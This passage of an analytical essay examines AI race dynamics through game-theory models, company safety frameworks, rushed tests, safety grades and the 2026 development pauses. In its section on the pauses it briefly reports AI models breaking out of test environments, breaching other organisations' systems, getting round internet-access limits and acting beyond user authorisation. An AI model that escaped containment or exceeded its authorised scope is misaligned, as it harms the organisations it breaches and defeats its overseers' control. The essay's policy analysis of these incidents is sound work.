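Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which reflects only the cost of receiving the profits later. For a company deciding alone, it is about 8.3%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from the delay in profits, 0.5 from the ignored losses and 7.5 from the prize.

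| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% (its rivals 35%) | – | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every company also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the last figure would fall to 4.1%.

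These figures are the inputs and outputs of a scenario, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments. He assumed the 50% share and then set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose it. The model can't show that AI companies are racing or how dangerous that is, because Gan assumed both.

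The results depend heavily on the inputs. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain from the rule. Below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model would lead companies to race at the assumed rate. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a general estimate of 5 to 10%, but he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

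The best common rule is barely plausible as a policy. Companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability, which is close to a halt. The takeoff still ends after 69 months, mainly because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would give the companies nearly 3,000 times as much by then. Customers would have to keep paying for those chips while the product improved very slowly. A rule that added at most a year is more like something a government might try, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

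The comparison between rows is more informative than the percentages. A company that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every company. Its rivals slow down a little, but the danger from their models remains.

#### Leading by example

Anthropic has long had a different answer to the problem, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety as well. In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies usually then became much more interested in the practice.

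In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that others follow it in both races. He also thinks Anthropic's standards would be far too low even if everyone adopted them. Amodei's example is believable for practices that attract good engineers, but a slower release schedule is harder to spread this way because companies that don't copy it gain customers.

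Gan describes another way to slow the race without a rule. If every company immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and all would have reason to choose the common pace. He concedes that real companies publish late and withhold some discoveries, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Gan's summary, the Accord has four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), have an internal team make sure these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and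 does not limit the speed of AI development.

Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could make companies take more care, but the companies would offset some of the benefit by spending more on capabilities. If all three companies in his model spent 25% of their computing power on safety and kept racing, they would raise their capability spending from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. That is a large improvement, and a government that couldn't get a speed limit might reasonably settle for it.

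The Accord could help more than this if its auditors let rivals know early when a company speeds up, as Fudenberg and Koh envision. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results. The companies might compare results at the regular meetings they plan to hold to set safety standards, though Gan points out that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, even when the motive is safety, so the second step of Amodei's plan probably needs government approval.

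A law would let each company slow down without having to trust its rivals, because they would have to slow down too. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region lack that assurance. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for such legislation. Zvi reports that Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The AI Futures Project also now thinks it may be best to start with regulation inside the United States, although its earlier plan, *AI 2040*, put international coordination first.

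#### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics say government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite two such critics, Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against technology monopolies, and Ben Horowitz of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier and others will struggle to catch up, which would make an agreement to slow down convenient for both companies.

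Gan's model partly supports the critics. With two companies, each devotes 11% of its computing power to capability. That share rises to 50% with three companies and to 95%, the most the model allows, with four. Taken literally, this is a reason for regulators to keep newcomers out, but the result depends on how one measures the danger. If each company adds a fixed amount of risk of its own, companies may devote less computing power to capability as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

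How much pacing protects the leaders depends on what the rule limits. Under Gan's common rule, every company cuts its research by the same proportion, so a follower can't catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, only the firm in front slows down, and the follower races until the two are level. A limit on everyone's research would therefore suit Anthropic and OpenAI well, but one that applied only at the frontier would protect them poorly. Neither model includes the cost of audits and licences, which would burden small companies most.

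Pacing is a problem for Washington because it lets followers catch up, and those followers include China. Chinese developers might not catch up if they depend on American work as much as ChinaTalk estimates, but a president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" won't want to rely on that.

### Two governments

Governments face the same problem with no law above them. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that make a single, simultaneous choice whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability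 x, which is less than a half.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it brings on the cost c. Take A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, again as an invented example. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 60 = 18, and everything depends on whether c is smaller or larger than that:

| This country | Its rival | This country's payoff if c = 10 | This country's payoff if c = 30 |
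|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 78 | 58 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 60 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 60 instead of 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country accelerates only if it expects its rival to. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Convincing Washington and Beijing that AGI is dangerous would therefore not be enough, because each would also have to believe that the other was convinced and was acting on it.

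Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. When each country sticks to one policy, restraint can last in the prisoner's dilemma only if going slowly earns more than going fast before AGI arrives. With the numbers above and c = 10, it must earn 0.9 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 8 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is when people would most want it. It also isn't obvious why going slowly should earn more in the meantime, since faster development usually brings better products.

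Rivals can more easily cooperate on slowing down if each threatens to race forever after any breach. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, restraint then only has to leave each country better off than mutual racing would. The threat only works if countries can detect each other's breaches.

The two countries in the model are identical and agree about the risks, unlike real governments. If Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about being first, as Abraham and colleagues also suggest, it has less reason to accelerate than the model implies. A second-mover advantage would also change the game, because a country that can copy the winner cheaply has less to fear from losing.

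#### When the follower gambles

The RAND model also leaves out who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, includes it. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity measures how much a state minds losing.

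A follower tends to wait if it has little chance of winning or could accept losing. It becomes dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to win by taking risks. It then deploys technology it doesn't yet understand, and the leader may also take more risks, partly to win before the follower causes a disaster. In that situation, the world becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it can then compete with technology it understands better.

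In this model, more enmity never reduces the danger, but a larger gap can raise or lower it. This matters for Amodei's plan to slow down at home while tightening controls on chips for China. The controls might make China more cautious if they left it too far behind to compete, but could make it less cautious if they left it a few months behind and angrier. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to manage the gap between great powers, and suggest reducing the enmity instead. China's apparent lack of hurry to reach AGI is somewhat reassuring, since a government that doesn't think the first AGI decides everything has little reason to take risks to build it first.

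They also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their low-enmity examples, one state is ahead and both hold back if deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the technology safer but a disaster more likely, because both states would now deploy it. This only happens within a certain range of risk, and once both states are deploying the technology anyway, any further safety improvement helps. But it suggests that a short pause that made AI look safe without making it safe could be worse than no pause.

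#### What the two governments can check

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead. Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington could quickly say that nobody had ordered the attack, and Beijing might believe it. That would reduce the risk of accidental war without requiring either side to reveal how advanced its models are.

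The dialogue could help in a different way, by letting officials who meet regularly find out how seriously the other side takes the danger. That would be useful in the high-cost version of the RAND model, where the countries' problem is that neither knows what the other expects. In the prisoner's dilemma, talking doesn't help, because each government would want to accelerate even if it believed everything the other said. Trump's public comments suggest that he thinks the prize outweighs the risk. If so, an agreement to slow down would need either a change of mind or a penalty for breaking it.

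Any such agreement would also need a way for each side to check what the other is doing. A government can estimate how many advanced chips its rival has, and a very large data centre is hard to hide. But the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model, so counting them is a better guide to how fast a country could develop AI than to how fast it is doing so. A limit like Gan's, which allows large data centres but almost no research in them, would be especially hard to check from outside. Inspectors would have to see how the chips were being used, and it is hard to imagine either government giving the other's inspectors the employee-like access that Amodei wants for evaluators in American companies.

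Inspection wouldn't have to be perfect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a slower pace despite some secrecy, as long as cheating is detected before the cheater gets too far ahead. If two governments thought the danger was great enough, they might therefore accept slower and cruder checks than two companies would need. But even perfect inspection wouldn't give them a reason to slow down if they thought the danger was small.

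## What AI companies did under competition

AI companies have weakened safety pledges, rushed some tests and published some safety documents late. In 2026 they also stopped training runs and held back models they could have sold. Competitive pressure might explain the first set of actions, and the second might show companies resisting that pressure, but both could have other causes.

A fall in safety work doesn't by itself show that competition caused it. A company might also test less because testing is expensive, because it is too optimistic about its model, or because it has learned that a danger is smaller than it feared. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish race dynamics, which press companies to deploy systems before testing them adequately, from corporate indifference, which leads companies to accept known risks for profit. A company with no rivals could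 be just as indifferent to those risks.

The most useful evidence would therefore be a company saying it acted because of its rivals, or shortening its testing schedule just after a competitor announced a launch.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most leading American developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Twelve companies published one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), though their record of keeping their promises can be mixed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both include provisions about competitors.

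#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

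A clause headed "Marginal risk" covers the possibility that another developer will release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change its own requirements in that field, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
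- OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its precautions would achieve less in such a world. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal from ChatGPT protects fewer people. OpenAI added the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

When it announced the framework, OpenAI put the point more bluntly: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

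The third condition protects less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50% (invented figures). OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. The rival couldn't use a similar clause to go lower, because it would already be the less protective of the two. The clause therefore wouldn't drive both companies to zero. But if the rival had hardly any safeguards, OpenAI's minimum would be close to zero. Only the first condition would then limit how far OpenAI could reduce its safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

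Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, partly by considering the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI attached none of the three conditions to this assessment. But when OpenAI rates how much a model would help an amateur make biological weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model can't make OpenAI's look harmless.

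The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards, but not that competition has already affected them. OpenAI has to announce any change it makes under the clause, so outsiders should find out if it ever makes one.

#### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic gave up a safety promise. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

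The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

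It still makes some promises that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic believes about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All those with such a model, or about to have one, can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
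| One of them has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". None of the three covers the situation people worry about most, a race in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

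Anthropic partly filled this gap in April, when it added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The line was still there in July. But it is much weaker than a promise to pause, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic said it made the rewrite because of a "collective action problem". If it paused while its rivals carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing the rule in advance rather than excusing a past failure to pause.

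In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies didn't clearly show that the risk was high. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.
- The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time its models became this capable.
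- A single company might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

A company with no competitors would also have found it hard to measure biological risk or keep out foreign spies, but it could have kept its promise and waited until the safeguards existed. Anthropic risked falling behind its rivals if it waited, so competition probably influenced its decision even where its other reasons were true.

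The *Wall Street Journal* said competitive pressure led Anthropic to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, which fits the company's own explanation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that this account leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

The same rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. Anthropic also kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it says it could provide at a reasonable cost. It therefore promised more disclosure and less restraint. A company under pressure from rivals might well choose that combination, because publishing a report delays it much less than pausing would.

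Anthropic's earlier changes are harder to interpret. In October 2024 it began allowing up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three. It said the shorter interval had made teams run frequent tests instead of designing better ones. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard for more dangerous models, it decided that the standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public one.

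Both changes reduced what Anthropic had to do, and Anthropic didn't mention a rival when explaining either one. Either a company in a hurry or a careful one that had learned from experience could have given the same explanations.

#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", and that some of the four had cited conditions that depended on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

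The finding is evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta promised less, but it is weaker evidence of why they did so. The Institute doesn't say in its summary which of the four companies blamed competitors. It urged Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and could not tell who in the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It advised Meta to make its danger thresholds measurable and have its framework audited.

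xAI isn't on the list of companies that retreated, but it had less to retreat from. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If we judged companies only by the pledges they had weakened, xAI would look more responsible than Anthropic, which would be absurd.

### Hurried tests and late documents

A rule about a future danger may never apply, but every new model needs testing. Outsiders know about the hurried tests mostly from journalists' unnamed sources.

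OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, and that it had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT allege that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, which was about to present new versions of its Gemini models. Google's event took place the day after the launch. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, and the allegation is not proof. If it is right, this would be a clear case of a competitor's launch shortening a safety test. OpenAI's internal messages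 from spring 2024 could confirm or refute it.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months, and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. In the framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional slower, deeper investigations. A later model may also need less testing if it closely resembles an earlier one. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but GPT-4 was far more capable than anything the company had sold before.

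More frequent releases also make time per model a misleading figure. A hypothetical company that tests two models a year for 24 weeks each does 48 weeks of testing. If it tests ten models for five weeks each, it does 50 weeks, even though each model gets about a fifth as much time. The journalists and the company could therefore both be right.

Even if better tests made a faster schedule possible, competition may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to adopt it. OpenAI chooses how often to release a model, and one obvious reason to release often is that Google and Anthropic do.

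#### Missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a model card or system card, with an important new model. Several of these reports came late or not at all in 2025:

| Model | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google released it in March and published a model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental, and Google had already tested it for safety |
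| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI released it in April without a system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | xAI released it in July and published a model card in August | An adviser said that xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities |

There is strong evidence that these companies were slow to publish their test results, because anyone can check the dates. They may still have tested their models thoroughly, so the delay is only weak evidence that they tested less. None of them blamed competitors for the delay.

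Competitors pushed xAI towards more disclosure when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a report. Anthropic also claims that its own example influenced competitors, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. The timing is suggestive, but those companies may have been planning frameworks anyway.

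Companies now produce some of this documentation to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedures for meeting requirements in California and the European Union. If companies publish safety reports more promptly, regulation may be the reason, even if competition has not eased.

#### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. According to press reports in May 2024, the team never got that much. Its two leaders left that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

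If the reports are right, OpenAI broke its promise and did less safety work than it had planned. It's less clear that a rival caused this. Competition makes it more urgent to use chips for new products, but OpenAI would have wanted revenue even without rivals.

### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and protection against threats to human survival.

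| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The leading companies have the best grades, and the French company Mistral, which is well behind them, came last. One might expect the reverse if competition at the front made companies careless. But the leaders also have more money for safety and face closer scrutiny, and a company that is behind may take more risks to catch up, as it does in some of the formal models. The ranking fits several explanations, and none of the 37 indicators measures competitive pressure.

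The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen since the previous index in December 2025, while Meta's had risen. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that the four companies became less careful in those six months, because the Institute had added indicators on serious incidents and military use.

Low grades can also reflect secrecy. In December the Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the weaker companies' results partly to "limited disclosure". A company that tested its models well but published nothing would score badly, though the public would have no good reason to trust it.

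The Institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute's politics. This matters little for the finding on weakened pledges, since anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

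The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model inside the company "before broad internal use rather than after". This implies that OpenAI has done the assessments too late, though outsiders would need dates to confirm it. The timing matters in the race to automate AI research because a developer gains most from a new model by using it immediately.

### Pauses and shelved models in 2026

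From July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Over the following months, AI companies slowed some of their own work:

| What the company did | How long it lasted | Connection with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused work on its coming model Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules (August) | Until the work met the rules | Astra wasn't involved in the July incident |
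| OpenAI paused the late stage of training that prepares models for release (August) | Two weeks | OpenAI named the incident as one of two causes |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks | Its own models had breached real systems during tests |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A model in training had got round limits on internet access |
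| OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No new date announced | The model had failed internal safety tests |
| Meta delayed a Muse model (by September) | Not stated | Meta cited safety and security concerns |
| Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models (autumn) | Six weeks | None, according to Anthropic |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) connected the August pause with the escape of an unreleased model. OpenAI gave a second cause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack, at which the 2025 framework required safeguards during development. Help Net Security had reported this a week earlier in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to the Free Press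 Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also said that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach.

The Astra decision is better evidence of restraint than the other August pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had hurt anyone. Its written rule seems to have had some effect, but OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The 2025 rule allowed a release once OpenAI had adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were adequate.

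#### Restraint or reaction

A company that pauses after an accident while its competitors carry on is still showing restraint under competition, even though the accident gave it a reason to stop. Such pauses therefore count against the view that competition prevents any developer from slowing down alone.

They count for much less against the charge that companies cut corners earlier, because a company that adds safety measures after an incident may have skimped on safety for years. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the July incident had made it realise its safety assumptions weren't strong enough. That sounds like overoptimism, which haste might have encouraged, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

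Some of the restraint delayed work at OpenAI. Business Today quotes Amelia Glaese, who leads research and safety there, as saying that when training runs fell short of the new requirements, people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met them. In November, OpenAI admitted in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements had slowed its releases. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

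Epoch AI's index can be used to estimate roughly how much progress the companies might have lost by pausing. At the index's trend of 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses would have set it back about one point in total, and Anthropic's six-week delay would have set it back about 1.6 points. These are upper estimates, because each pause stopped only part of a company's work, but OpenAI led its closest rivals by only two or three points in May.

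The pauses were a smaller sacrifice than they look, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. OpenAI was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that heavy use of Astra had forced the company to stop selling new subscriptions to its $200 plan. A company in that position might use idle training chips to serve paying customers, but there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

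In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI found the problem before any customer could use the model, and held it back. But safety and commercial interest both favoured waiting, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

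Meta's delay is difficult to assess because Mark Zuckerberg didn't say how much testing it allowed, and the example suited his argument that companies can restrain themselves. He mentioned it while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

Anthropic's six-week delay would be the best counterexample to the race theory if outsiders could confirm it. The company said it made the decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays reporting by TechCrunch. If so, a leading developer slowed down without an accident forcing it to, despite having close rivals behind it. But Anthropic had also been urging the whole industry to slow down, so it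 had its reputation to protect.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that its own pause hurt it competitively and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies used comparable standards. Altman had already told staff that he was considering a pause coordinated with rivals. If OpenAI is telling the truth, it felt the competitive pressure in the models and sometimes resisted it. But it also has a reason to emphasize the harm to its position, because it is asking for common standards that would bind its competitors.

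### How to test for the effect of a rival

Anthropic's own explanation shows that competition weakened at least one important promise. OpenAI's clause shows that it planned for the same pressure. The evidence that rivals shortened actual tests is much weaker, since it rests on unnamed sources and a lawsuit. The pauses of 2026 show only that competition doesn't always win.

A causal test would have to compare what a company did with what it would have done if a rival had acted differently. Surprise launches can help make this comparison. For example, American companies could hardly have planned their testing around the release of DeepSeek's R1. If the models they were about to release got less testing than planned after R1 came out, while similar models that faced no new competitor did not, R1 would be the most likely cause.

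In an invented example, two companies each plan 30 days of tests on a new model. A rival unexpectedly launches a product that competes with the first company's, and the first company finishes its tests in 18 days. The second company faces no new competitor and finishes in 27. Better automation might explain the three days the second company saved and three of the 12 days the first company saved. The other nine probably resulted from the rival's launch. A real study would need many such pairs, because any single model might be unusually easy to test.

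Testing hours alone could be misleading, because an automated test may do in an hour what used to take an expert a week. Researchers would also need to know which dangers each company tested for and how many serious faults it discovered only after release. If testing time fell and the number of faults discovered after release didn't rise, greater efficiency would be the better explanation for the shorter tests.

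Figures on computing power would have to show the share used for safety research each month, with the same definition of safety research for every company. Otherwise a company could raise its share by relabelling ordinary product work as safety. If a company's share fell whenever a competitor took the lead, that would be strong evidence of race dynamics, especially if its total supply of chips hadn't changed.

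Records of release decisions might be the most revealing. They would show each launch's original planned date, the safety team's advice, and the reasons for any change. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. If they did so mostly in weeks when Google or Anthropic was about to release something, cost or optimism would be hard to accept as the reason for the rejections.

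Companies have little reason to publish such records, and outsiders would need a way to check them. InfoCom notes that OpenAI has released figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress, but that the figures come from internal code and nobody else can verify them. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could collect better data if the companies let them see launch plans as well as models. They would have to start before the next surprise launch, because a company that writes down its original schedule afterwards can easily make it fit what happened.

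## The competing frames compared

Whether a developer should shorten a safety test to stay ahead depends partly on what being ahead is worth. Someone who expects the first AGI to settle world politics might accept a risk that would seem absurd for an ordinary software launch. People describe the competition in seven main ways, which differ over who is competing and for what:

| Frame | Players | Prize | Finish line | Usual policy |
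|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | The American and Chinese governments | Military superiority | None, unless one side disarms the other | Build faster and restrict chips, or negotiate limits |
| Winner-take-all market | Companies | Lasting control of the market | One company shuts out the rest | Invest early and heavily |
| Long competition over adoption | Countries, companies and their users | Wide use and influence over standards | None | Spread the technology |
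| No race worth running | Countries and companies | A modest, temporary advantage | None | Weigh costs and benefits, as with other industries |
| Security dilemma | Powerful states | Safety from a rival's superintelligence | Superintelligence | Threaten to sabotage dangerous projects |
| Shared hazard | Anyone close to AGI | Supremacy, if the AI works | The first launch of AGI | Make launching first less rewarding |
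| Normal technology | Companies, users and regulators | Gradual economic gains | None | Regulate uses and prepare for failures |

Each description has some evidence on its side and a weak point:

| Frame | Best evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Both countries' armed forces want AI, and Washington restricts chips | Private companies build most of the leading models, mainly for civilians |
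| Winner-take-all market | Few companies can afford the largest training runs | Rivals keep catching up, and customers can switch |
| Long competition over adoption | Electricity and computing paid off as they spread, over decades | AI that improved itself might not follow that pattern |
| No race worth running | Followers have quickly matched most advances in AI models | A self-improving leader might get too far ahead to copy |
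| Security dilemma | States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes | A state might not notice in time that a rival had gone too far |
| Shared hazard | Losing control of AI could hurt winner and loser alike | It assumes that the rival will launch anyway |
| Normal technology | Hospitals, banks and factories adopt new technology slowly | Some dangerous uses, such as hacking, need little adoption |

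### Arms race or market

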